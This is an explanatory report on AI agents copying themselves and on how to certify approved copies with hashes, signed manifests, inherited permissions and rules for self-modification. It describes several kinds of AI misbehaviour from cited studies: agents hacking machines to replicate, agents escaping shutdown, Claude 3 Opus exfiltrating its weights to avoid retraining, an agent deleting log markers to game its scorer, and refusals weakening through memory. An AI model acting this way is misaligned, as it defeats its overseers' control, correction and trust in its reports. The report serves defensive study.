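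According to the step-by-step counts, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in every run they did not refuse, and their failures came later, during installation. Opus 4.5 started the model in 26 of 37 runs but had it answering in only 6, whereas Opus 4.6 had it answering in 29 of 36. On these easy targets, the progress over the nine months between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 was therefore almost entirely in moving large files and getting a model to run. Customers want these skills in a coding agent, so a developer can hardly train them away.

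Opus 4.6 leaves behind a Qwen model, so its descendants would replicate at Qwen's rate, not its own. Air and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-122B over several generations by saving a machine on which a copy had succeeded and starting the next attempt from there, against a different target. The success rate fell from 19% to 9% and then 6%, again excluding refusals. If each copy had only one attempt, an unbroken chain of three would happen about once in 1,000 tries. The agents often failed for mundane reasons that a better harness might fix, such as running out of context or a file transfer timing out.

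An agent can still copy itself from machine to machine in a chain. In a separate demonstration, an agent using Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. Air and colleagues had set up the machines, each with suitable hardware and a security weakness, and arranged for each copy to find the next target. They describe only one such run, which shows that a chain can happen but not how often. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a later prototype from researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow, which also runs its model on the machines it compromises.

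### How far the test machines resemble real ones

Security experts mostly accepted Palisade's result but questioned how much it applies to real systems. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Each target had one deliberately planted weakness and no defensive software, and stored login details where real systems rarely keep them. Air and colleagues list these limitations themselves and add that finding powerful, reachable and badly secured machines is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. They did not test that step.

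File size is another obstacle. The weights and other files for Qwen3.5-122B come to about 119 gigabytes. Transferring them would take about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, as in a data centre, but 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present because of the resources it needs. He and other experts were more worried about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks.

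The experts also pointed out that moving so much data across a monitored network would look suspicious. Air and colleagues agree that the traffic is visible, but note that companies working with AI routinely move large models and start new model servers. They also compare the 30 to 60 minutes each replication took with the median of 10 days companies take to detect an intrusion. That comparison seems too pessimistic, because the median covers all sorts of intrusions, many of them much harder to notice than a 119-gigabyte transfer. Still, it suggests that a person reading alerts the next morning would be too late, so detection would have to trigger an automatic response.

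Palisade has also published a simulator, described in The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. It uses the measured success rates and copying times and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. With the figures for Opus, it produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit, but it is a very loose one, because the supply of targets would run out first and because in the experiment Opus made copies of the less capable Qwen model.

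Anthropic's study of October 2026 addresses the objection about hardware by examining whether small models could spread through household devices, which are cheap, numerous and badly protected. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that in one experiment, 15 television boxes costing about $55 each jointly ran a model with about 25 billion parameters. In another, a model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on 8 of 9 unfamiliar types of hardware. A data centre is therefore not strictly necessary, although the television boxes were slow.

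Running a model on such devices is only part of replicating on them. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out the various steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in a simplified test with some security steps removed. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* adds that GLM-5.2 was the only model with published weights to do so. But GLM-5.2 is presumably far too big for a handful of television boxes, since GLM-4.7, an earlier model in the series, has 358 billion parameters. Anthropic has shown one model running on household devices and another completing a simplified replication, but has not yet shown a single model doing both.

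Anthropic expects small models to close that gap by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, though the test is easier than replication in the real world. Even then, it expects such agents to face a trade-off between speed and stealth, because each newly infected device would have to receive several gigabytes of data, and devices running one model together would exchange unusual traffic.

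### Copying that nobody asked for

Propensity is harder to measure, because a situation that might prompt an agent to copy itself often comes close to asking it to. In one of their March 2025 scenarios, Pan and colleagues gave an agent a file with a notice that the current system would be permanently shut down and replaced. They told it to analyse the file and try to maintain "the system's persistent operation" during the upgrade. The agent set up a copy of its old version on another server. Pan and colleagues treat this as spontaneous replication, but the agent could equally have been obeying a badly worded order, and they describe only one trial with one model. The result matters even if the agent was only obeying, because system administrators often write badly worded orders.

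Liu and colleagues tested a similar situation on 21 model variants, most of them from 2024 and 2025. They told each agent to keep its service available while an automated process kept shutting down its running instances. A ready-made package let the agents launch new instances without moving any weights, and 18 of the 21 variants launched at least one. Only seven ever created a separate deployment that the shutdown process did not reach, which the researchers counted as escape. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70% of runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%.

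Many of the agents made too many copies, to no purpose. Qwen2.5-72B kept increasing the number of instances in the deployment that was being cut, and never escaped. Gemini 2.5 Flash went beyond three instances in 80% of runs but escaped in only 20%. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a working new deployment, saw that the old one was still shrinking, mistook this for a failure and made another. This behavior doesn't require a drive to survive, because an agent that misreads its situation can fill a cluster with copies while trying to do its job. A limit on copying could address that danger whatever the agent's motives.

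Some experiments come closer to testing whether a model would try to copy itself, rather than only whether it can. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the chance, the model copied its own weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Air and colleagues also cite AISI, which reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as measured capability rose.

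These findings are compatible, because how likely an agent is to try to replicate itself depends on the situation. If an agent makes no attempt in 300 runs, a tester can be about 95% confident that it would try in fewer than 1% of such runs. But this holds only for situations like the one tested. The agent might act differently after reading a notice that it will be replaced, or it might have behaved well in the test only because it recognised it as one.

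### What a pass or a failure shows

An agent's failure on a component test can support the claim that it is unable to replicate. AISI reasons that "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate", but limits this claim to the model of replication it is considering. A skill that is necessary for one route to replication may be unnecessary for another. For example, an agent that cannot pass an identity check will have trouble renting computers as an ordinary customer, but a human accomplice could pass the check for it, and Palisade's agents did not need to rent because they took over someone else's machine. Before relying on a failed test, an evaluator should ask whether the agent could replicate without the skill it lacks.

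The agent must also have made a real effort, with good tools. GPT-5.1 produced no working copies in the 85 runs it did not refuse, which puts its true success rate below about 3.5% with that harness and those prompts. The rate could be quite different with another harness. Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies' earlier tests did not bring out the models' full ability, and they publish their own harness so that others can check. If a template fixes the weights, harness and tools together, the evaluator should test that exact combination, and again with the best harness available. The second test is needed because somebody who steals the weights will not keep the approved harness.

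An agent that succeeds at every component of replication may still be unable to replicate. Anthropic's small models, for example, could do the steps but struggled to put them together. Success in an end-to-end test is stronger evidence, but only about conditions like those of the test. If an agent completes the whole sequence against a weak target, the remaining obstacles to replication elsewhere are mostly external: better defences, scarce hardware and people watching the network. A developer should then treat the agent as capable and assess how strong those obstacles are where it will run.

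These end-to-end tests leave out what is probably the easiest way for many commercial agents to copy themselves, which is to install their harness on another machine and keep using a rented model. TechRadar reports that Anthropic warns of agents that would do this with stolen accounts. An agent that fails every test of copying weights could still copy itself this way, so a developer who rents out a model should test for it separately.

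Finally, a finding that a model cannot replicate itself may not hold even for its next version. In Palisade's test, the success rate rose from 16% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released three months later.

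## Writing a template that a copy can be checked against

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to process invoices. The agent reads the bills that suppliers email, looks up the matching purchase orders and drafts payments, which an employee releases. The company wants extra copies at the end of each month, when most bills arrive, and wants every copy to be the agent it tested. Someone therefore has to write down what that agent consists of, precisely enough for a program to check a new copy against the description and accept or refuse it. Most of that check relies on two standard cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures.

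### Hashes and signatures

A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called the file's hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 64 characters. Changing even one letter gives an unrelated hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a copy's weights have the same hash as the tested weights, they are for all practical purposes the same file, and a computer can check this without anyone understanding what the weights do.

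A hash does not show who approved the file. Someone who replaces the weights could also replace the hash in the template. The certifier prevents this with a digital signature, which it computes from the template's hash and a private key that only it has. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating machine-learning files, explains that the recipient recomputes the hash and checks the signature against it. *Modelstamp* (2026) describes a simpler method in which both sides share one secret key. That may suit a single team, but anyone who can check such a template can also forge one, so a certifier with many customers needs separate private and public keys.

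Everyone must also format the template the same way before hashing it. Otherwise, two templates with the same contents but different spacing would have different hashes. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) solves this problem for tool requests by first converting each one to a single standard form.

Software companies have signed their programs for decades, and many also publish a bill of materials, which lists a program's components. Both practices are spreading to AI. OpenSSF Model Signing, a standard described in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), produces a signed statement with a hash for each of a model's files, and the bill-of-materials format CycloneDX has a version for machine learning. A template could combine the two by listing the agent's parts in a bill of materials that the certifier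 signs. A model card, the descriptive page that a developer publishes with a model, can't replace this because it doesn't guarantee that the running model is the one described, as *AI Identity* (2026) notes.

According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers on open model-sharing sites rarely sign a whole release. They tend to leave prompt templates and configuration files unsigned, even though these may contain an agent's instructions.

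A valid signature proves that a file is the one the certifier approved, but not that the file behaves well. If the certifier's tests missed a rare failure, the signed file will still have it. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest publisher can also sign a model it has tampered with, and the signature will still be valid.

### The fields of the template

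The invoice agent's template could be a ten-line manifest followed by a signature. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a similar manifest for a single tool, but only as an illustration.

| Field | Approved value | Rule for a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One model file, with its hash | Exact match |
| Harness | Version 4.2, with its hash | Exact match |
| Instructions | "Invoice rules", with their hash | Exact match, except for marked blanks |
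| Tools | Read mailbox, look up order, draft payment, with a hash for each | Exact match |
| Permissions | Read invoices and orders; draft payments up to €5,000 | Same or narrower, but must include reading orders |
| Memory policy | Supplier table may pass to copies; free-text notes may not | Same policy; contents may vary within it |
| Spawning rights | Up to four copies, which may launch none | Same or fewer |
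| Resource budget | 2,000 model calls a day, shared with any copies | Same or less |
| Responsible person | A named employee in accounts | May differ, but never blank |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027 | Same or earlier |

The weights must match exactly because nobody can predict the effects of a change by looking at it. The harness must match because it enforces the agent's limits and can change how well the same model performs, as the coding tests described earlier showed. Instructions are readable, but deleting "not" can reverse one, so they must match too, though the certifier can leave marked blanks for harmless details such as the date or the office name.

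Letting a copy have fewer tools than the template lists can be a mistake. Without the tool that looks up purchase orders, the invoice agent might draft payments without checking them. If the company wants a helper that only reads invoices, the certifier should test that smaller set of tools and list it as a separate variant. Permissions can usually be narrower than the template's. For example, a copy might be allowed to draft payments only up to €1,000. The permission to read purchase orders is an exception, because removing it has the same effect as removing the tool.

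The hash of a tool should cover its code, since someone could change the code and keep the name. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a certificate that does this for open-source tools. For a closed tool, the hash covers only the public description, so the supplier could change what the tool does without changing the hash.

The memory policy sets what kinds of data an agent may store and pass on, but not the data itself. In *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026), a new helper can inherit all of its parent's memory, a selected part of it, or none. Under the invoice agent's template, a helper can inherit only a table of supplier names, currencies and invoice layouts, and each column accepts only values from a fixed list.

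Spawning rights and the budget are upper limits, and choosing them is a separate problem. The responsible person may differ between copies, since each office may have its own. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports the legal scholar Kevin Werbach's proposal for a register of AI agents, in which each entry would name the responsible deployer and state the agent's function, data permissions and degree of autonomy. *Mandato* (2026) goes further and has a person or organisation with a verified identity sign the agent's mandate.

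The template needs an expiry date because test results go out of date as suppliers change their invoices and fraudsters change their methods. The date also limits the damage if the certifier withdraws approval and the news doesn't reach every copy. A few things can vary freely between copies, such as the machine each one runs on, its serial number and its notes on the current invoice. Each copy should always have its own credentials.

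### Four copies of the invoice agent

Whether a copy passes depends on what the check covers. The table compares a signature on the weights alone, a single hash of everything including memory, and the manifest above.

| Proposed copy | Signature on weights alone | One hash of everything | Manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Compressed weights | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses until the certifier tests and lists that file |
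| Added email tool | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Six months of memory | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts without the notes |

Even an identical copy will not do exactly what the tested agent did. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) that the same agent can take different steps each time it does the same task, because the model's output is partly random. A match with the template means only that the certifier's test results are as informative about the copy as about the original.

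The IT department compressed the copy's weights so that it could run on cheaper hardware. Compression (quantization) stores each number less precisely, for example in about 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the file to roughly a quarter of its size. Refusing this copy is reasonable, because compression can change what a model does and the certifier tested only the full version. The certifier can also test the compressed file and add its hash to the template.

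Exact matching is too strict when another office compresses the same weights on a different type of computer. Liu and Tsai tried this with one model on two types of processor, and under default settings three of the four compression methods produced different files. For one of these methods, the two versions' scores on predicting text differed by 0.06%, which could be chance. An exact-match check would reject the second file even though it is probably as good as the first. However, two agents that predict text equally well might still pay different invoices.

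The certifier could instead approve a recipe: the original weights and every setting used to compress them. Anyone could then repeat the compression and compare hashes. Debian, a free operating system, does something similar for ordinary programs, and rebuild tests reproduce over 96% of its packages exactly. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and none recorded all the settings needed, though the file format has no field for some of them. When Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings for four of the collections, they reproduced seven of the eight files exactly on ordinary PC processors. A matching rebuild shows that the compressed file came from the stated weights and settings, but not that the original weights were good or that compressing them did no harm.

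An accountant gave another copy an email tool so that it could ask suppliers for missing details. A signature on the weights alone would not detect this, because the weights have not changed. The copy fails the check against the manifest, and it should, because the tested agent could read confidential invoices but could not send them to anyone outside the company. Kaptein and his co-authors use a similar example, a database query followed by an external email, to show that two permitted actions can be harmful together. The certifier therefore can't approve the email tool by testing it on its own.

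A list of tools is less useful for agents that can write and run code. Kaptein and colleagues imagine an agent that bypasses the monitored email tool by writing its own function for sending email. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon software that lets agents add their own tools but allows each new tool to use only permissions the agent already has. With a system like that, a template could keep the permissions fixed and let the tools vary.

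The last copy starts with everything its parent stored in six months of work, including the invoice layouts of 300 suppliers and some notes in plain English. One note says that invoices from a supplier called Northgate don't need a purchase order. The parent wrote it after an employee let a single late order through. All the approved files still match, and Zhou's certificate excludes memory because it changes so often, so the copy still counts as the approved agent, although it may now draft payments to Northgate without the most important check. But hashing the memory would be too strict, because the agent would stop matching its template as soon as it stored anything. Under the manifest, the copy gets the supplier table but not the notes, so it loses some that were probably useful.

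### Comparing behaviour instead of files

Since matching files can be both too strict and too loose, a certifier might prefer to compare behaviour. The tested agent and the proposed copy would process the same set of invoices, and the copy would pass if it handled them the same way. This test could let through the harmless second compression, and it could catch the bad note if the set included a Northgate invoice. It is also useful to a company that rents its model, because the company has no weights to hash and must otherwise trust the provider's version number.

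However, it is hard to say what counts as the same behaviour. Zhou compared repeated answers from nine models, character by character. The most consistent model scored 0.987 out of 1 and the least consistent 0.169, so a test that required identical text would often reject an identical copy. A lenient test can accept a different model. Zhou's threshold for prose is 0.10, but answers from different providers' models scored 0.114 on average, so a typical substitute would pass. Zhou wrongly describes 0.114 as well below the threshold, but does go on to combine four measures of similarity. Invoice agents are easier to compare, because the certifier can ignore the wording and check only the supplier, amount and order number in each draft payment.

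A finite test can also miss differences. If a copy handles a fraction *p* of all invoices differently, its chance of passing *n* randomly chosen tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Zhou calculates that when a copy passes 50 tests, the certifier can be 99% confident only that *p* is below about 9%. For a company with 10,000 invoices a month, that could mean almost 900 handled differently. With 200 tests the limit falls to 2.3%, and lowering it to one invoice in 10,000 would take about 46,000 tests.

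This calculation assumes that real invoices resemble the test invoices, but fraudsters choose which invoices to send. If a copy mishandles one unusual kind of invoice, random tests will probably miss it, while a fraudster who discovers it can send only that kind. More tests cannot fully solve this problem, because for any finite list of test invoices, someone could write a program that handles all of them correctly and mishandles the next one.

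Behavioural tests are therefore more useful for deciding which files to approve than for checking whether a copy is the approved agent. They can also show whether an agent's memory has changed its behaviour, which a hash of the approved files cannot show.

### Why a copy may not have more authority than its parent

A copy can match its template and still have too much power. Suppose an office limits its invoice agent to payments of €1,000, although the template allows €5,000. If the agent could launch a copy with the €5,000 limit, it could get around its own limit by having the copy make the larger payments. A copy's permissions must therefore stay within both its parent's and the template's.

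*DelegateGuard* (2026) states this rule precisely. The child's purpose must be the same as the parent's or narrower. Its permitted data, operations and destinations for results must all be among the parent's, and it must be allowed to launch fewer further generations than the parent. In the paper's example, a parent that can send results to the user and to internal systems may create a formatting agent that can send them only to the user. The software refuses a child that could also send them to an outside web address.

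Under this rule, no chain of launches can increase an agent's authority, because each copy can have only permissions that its parent has. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves this with a one-line induction. The strict limit on generations also means that a copy is never quite identical to its parent, because if it had the same right to launch copies, the chain would never have to end.

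The software must determine which of two permissions is narrower. This is easy with numbers and dates. It is also easy in an example from *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), where permission to read one customer's case is narrower than permission to read all support records. But "read all invoices from 2026" and "read all invoices from Germany" overlap without either containing the other. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) acknowledges that there is no general way to rank permissions and that each field of work needs its own method. A cautious certifier would therefore write permissions only as lists, limits and dates.

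Budgets need an additional rule because, unlike permissions, they add up across copies. If the invoice agent may make 2,000 model calls a day and gives each of four copies a budget of 2,000, no copy exceeds its parent's limit, but together they can make 8,000 calls. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore limits the sum of the copies' budgets to what the parent has left. Payment limits have the same weakness. Two copies could each draft a €4,900 payment to the same supplier, so the company also needs a limit on the total.

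The rule can stop an attack even if no software recognises it as one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a chain of agents that handles complaints for a government office. An instruction hidden in an attachment tells the agents to pay a refund of 5,000 rupees. The second-to-last agent requests the refund tool for the last one. The software refuses the request because the second-to-last agent never had that tool itself, but it still lets the last agent update the complaint's status.

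Darapaneni and colleagues also estimate how much such checks help, using invented figures. If 8% of handoffs request too much authority and nothing stops them, about 49% of tasks with eight handoffs end in an action outside the original authority. A check that catches 95% of these requests reduces the figure to about 3%. But in the same model, agents drift from the task's purpose in 34% of cases, and limits on authority don't reduce that.

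Parts of the rule already exist in working software. Eisenach and colleagues have a machine-checked proof that a child's permissions in their system never exceed its parent's at launch. No agent in the system can write its own permissions, and a parent lends its children part of its own budget. The proof does not cover permissions that a person grants later. Widely used products can be much less strict. Cai and colleagues found that helpers in a standard installation of OpenClaw could inherit memory and use resources beyond what their roles required. They got the same result with models from five other companies, so the fault lies in the harness rather than in a particular model.

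*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) points out that permission limits restrict what a sub-agent can obtain for itself, but not what its parent tells it. A copy with no access to the mailbox may still receive a supplier's bank details along with its task.

Permissions that were appropriate at launch can also become inappropriate later. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) treats the launch permissions as a maximum and checks at each action how much of that maximum still applies. This matters most when someone stops the parent because, as Reid and colleagues warn, its helpers may keep running unnoticed. A template can address this by requiring every copy's permissions to end when its parent stops.

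## Approving changes that an agent makes to itself

A template describes an agent as the certifier tested it, but an agent that does a job for months may find better ways to do it. Suppose the invoice agent's instructions tell it to stop whenever an invoice differs from its purchase order, even by a few cents. An employee reviews each of these invoices and nearly always releases the payment. After six months, the agent asks to change this instruction so it can ignore differences of up to 2%. The change would save the employee a lot of tedious work, but it would also let a dishonest supplier add 1.9% to every bill.

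The company could forbid an agent from changing itself, allow changes within settings that the certifier has already tested, require tests of each new version, or require a proof that the new version is better.

A ban on agents rewriting their own instructions is the easiest rule to enforce, because it only requires checking that the hash of the instructions matches the approved one. A person can still improve the agent by writing a new instruction and submitting it to the certifier. But the ban does not cover the agent's memory, which can change its behaviour a great deal.

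If the certifier had expected the request, it could have tested the agent with tolerances of €0, €1 and €5 and let the agent choose among them. This works for a few settings, but five settings with four values each already give 1,024 combinations, and nobody is likely to test them all. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), from the Spanish bank Santander, describes a small version of this approach in which six AI modules judged six technical designs. The system could revise the rule for combining the judgements, but only within fixed requirements and subject to an outside check. One revision raised the number of accepted designs from two to three and broke none of the requirements. This was a single run, and the higher number doesn't show that the system accepted the right designs.

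### Proof before change

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest rule in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The machine he describes may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with one program that does its work and another that searches for proofs. It also holds a set of axioms, which are formal statements about its hardware, its initial code, its environment and what counts as success. The search program looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now would bring more expected success than leaving the code alone. Once it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the search program.

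The option of leaving the code alone includes continuing to search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later, so the machine does not simply take the first small gain it finds. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best available, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. As Schmidhuber acknowledges, the machine must therefore ignore some real improvements, as well as any whose proofs would take too long to find. The axioms are a more serious obstacle for the invoice agent, because somebody would have to describe formally how suppliers, employees and fraudsters behave, and how a language model responds to every possible instruction. The value of the proof would also depend on how success was defined. If the definition counted only the employee's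 time, the agent could prove that it should ignore all differences.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, prove that no general procedure can decide whether a given change is an improvement. They also observe that developers of working systems have replaced proof with statistical checks. Proof is still useful for narrow properties. For example, the machine-checked proof mentioned earlier, that a child's permissions never exceed its parent's at launch, does not depend on a theory of how suppliers behave. A certifier can reasonably demand proof for permissions and tests for everything else.

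### Trusting a successor

An agent that uses proof to approve its own successor faces a further difficulty. In 2013, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered an agent that acts only after proving that its action meets some standard, such as being safe. The agent wants to build a successor that works the same way and uses the same axioms. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a paper that responds to their work, explains why this is harder than approving a single action. The agent cannot know which proofs its successor will find, so it must show in advance that all of them will be correct. Since the successor uses the same axioms, the agent would be vouching for its own reasoning.

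Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules this out. It holds that if a formal system of this kind can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. If S is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, a system that could prove that all its proofs were correct could also prove that 0 = 1, and would be worthless. The agent can approve a successor with weaker axioms, but if each generation does the same, each can prove less than the one before. Researchers call this problem the Löbian obstacle and the pattern it blocks "tiling". According to LessWrong's glossary entry *tiling agents*, an agent tiles when it creates similar or slightly better agents that go on to do the same.

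There are ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency* notes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff themselves constructed endless sequences of agents in which each agent can justify the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, says that such results covered only limited kinds of agents, such as those that settle for a good enough outcome. *Understanding Trust* (2025), by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, sketches basic results for agents that maximise expected utility, and credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

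A company with a human certifier can largely ignore Löb's theorem, because the certifier is not one of the agent's versions and relies on tests. The theorem is a reason not to accept an agent's own reasoning as approval of its successor.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made another point that matters more in practice. A ban on internal change does little if the agent may build a successor that includes the forbidden change and hand over its work. The invoice agent's instructions may be locked, but if it can run code and has a key to a rented model, it can start a helper that ignores differences of 2%. A certifier should therefore treat an agent's request to launch a different agent the same way as a request to change itself. The manifest does this by allowing the agent to launch only copies that match it.

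### Salib's argument that an AI might avoid self-improvement

An agent that cannot be sure what its successor will do may have a reason not to build one. Many writers on AI risk assume that an AI would want to improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. They also warn that a more capable AI could have goals that conflict with people's and could prevail over them. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that these writers have overlooked an implication of their warning. Such an AI would be just as dangerous to a less capable AI, including the one that built it. Salib, a law professor, uses words like "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.

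In one example, an AI that people rewarded for making paper clips has learned to value bending metal. It trains a better successor using the same reward, and the successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient. The successor would make more paper clips, but it would use up metal that the original would rather bend. Making exact copies does not necessarily solve the problem either, because if the AI's goal is to maximise the metal that it bends itself, every copy would compete with it for metal.

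Whether an AI would refrain from self-improvement depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest and alignment the hardest. In that case, the AI would understand the danger before it could improve itself, and would wait until it had solved alignment. An AI that learned to align its successors first would have no reason to wait. One that could improve itself before it recognised the danger would start, then stop when it recognised the danger.

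The argument also requires AIs to resist competitive pressure, since each might improve itself out of fear that others will. Salib thinks they could coordinate better than people, for instance by showing one another their code. He predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

A certifier should not rely on this reluctance. Salib's argument concerns systems that plan around goals of their own, and he explicitly leaves open that people could use narrower AI tools to improve AI. The argument is also weaker for small changes. For example, adding an instruction about invoices does not change the model's weights, and presumably does not change any goals it acquired in training.

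Where the argument does apply, an AI's reason for protecting its goals from its own successor would also be a reason to protect them from a developer who wanted to retrain it or restore an earlier version. Salib suggests that such AIs might sabotage human research on better models. The experiment described earlier, in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights after learning that it would be retrained, is consistent with that concern.

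### Tests in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the automated breeding programme for coding agents described earlier, replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started it with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files. The agent could rewrite its harness but not the weights of the model it used. Each round on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks from real software projects, works as follows:

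1. The software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have a better chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200.
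4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, the software adds it to the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the improvements were mundane. One replaced a tool that overwrote whole files with one that changed a single passage. Another made the agent attempt a task several times and choose the best result. The gains also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used during the run. With that model, the original harness solved 19% of 200 tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

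The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents. A certifier that approved only immediate improvements would have ended that line. It therefore makes sense to let experimental versions vary freely inside a sandbox and to require approval only before one does real work.

Zhang and colleagues took roughly these precautions. The agents ran in sandboxes with time limits and little network access, could change only their own code, and never worked in a real development environment. An archive kept every version, so the researchers could trace a change or go back to an earlier agent. The agents could not alter the procedure that chose the parents. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour, although the benchmarks measured programming and would not have detected most kinds of harmful behaviour.

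One agent did cheat in a separate experiment, in which the system tried to fix a fault where the model falsely claims to have used a tool and invents the results. The harness put markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool, and the scoring program detected invented results by looking for those markers in the model's own text. After only two rewrites, the agent achieved a perfect score of 2.0 by removing the markers, against its instructions. The model could still invent results, but the scoring program could no longer detect them. A more honest agent scored 1.67, so a certifier who relied on the score alone would have approved the agent that cheated. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring program from the agents, and found that such cheating was more common when they did not hide it. A certifier should also keep the logging out of the agent's reach.

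High scores can mislead even when nobody cheats. The winning agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used to compare agents, but only 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14% on both, so the smaller set was probably not much easier. When someone picks the highest of many noisy scores, that score is usually due partly to luck. A certifier should retest the chosen version on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

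Some later systems are harder to supervise in this way. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that *Gödel Agent* and *Hyperagents* let the system edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools during a job, so the certifier has no finished version to examine. A template could still allow this if the new tools had no permissions beyond the agent's own and were deleted when the job ended.

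### How safety declines as agents learn

An agent can become better at its job and less safe at the same time. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured the safety of agents before and after the agents improved themselves through their memory, workflow, weights or tools. The researchers call harmful drift from self-improvement "misevolution".

To test memory, Shao and colleagues used a coding agent that summarises its past attempts as strategies for later ones. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large model from Alibaba, and spent three rounds on ordinary programming tasks before they asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them, and the share for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The comparison doesn't show whether the content of the strategies mattered or whether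 any extra coding advice in the prompt would have weakened the refusals, but a certifier would have to withhold approval in either case.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson about its job from its memory. In a simulated customer service role, an agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it and began giving refunds too readily. By round 60, its safety had fallen sharply. A certifier who tested the agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. The invoice agent similarly turned one exception into a rule in its note about Northgate.

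Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models handwritten memories in which a bad shortcut had earned good feedback. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases, but no model took it without the memories. The researchers wrote the memories to tempt the models, so these figures show how easily a bad lesson can mislead an agent, but not how often agents learn one in real work.

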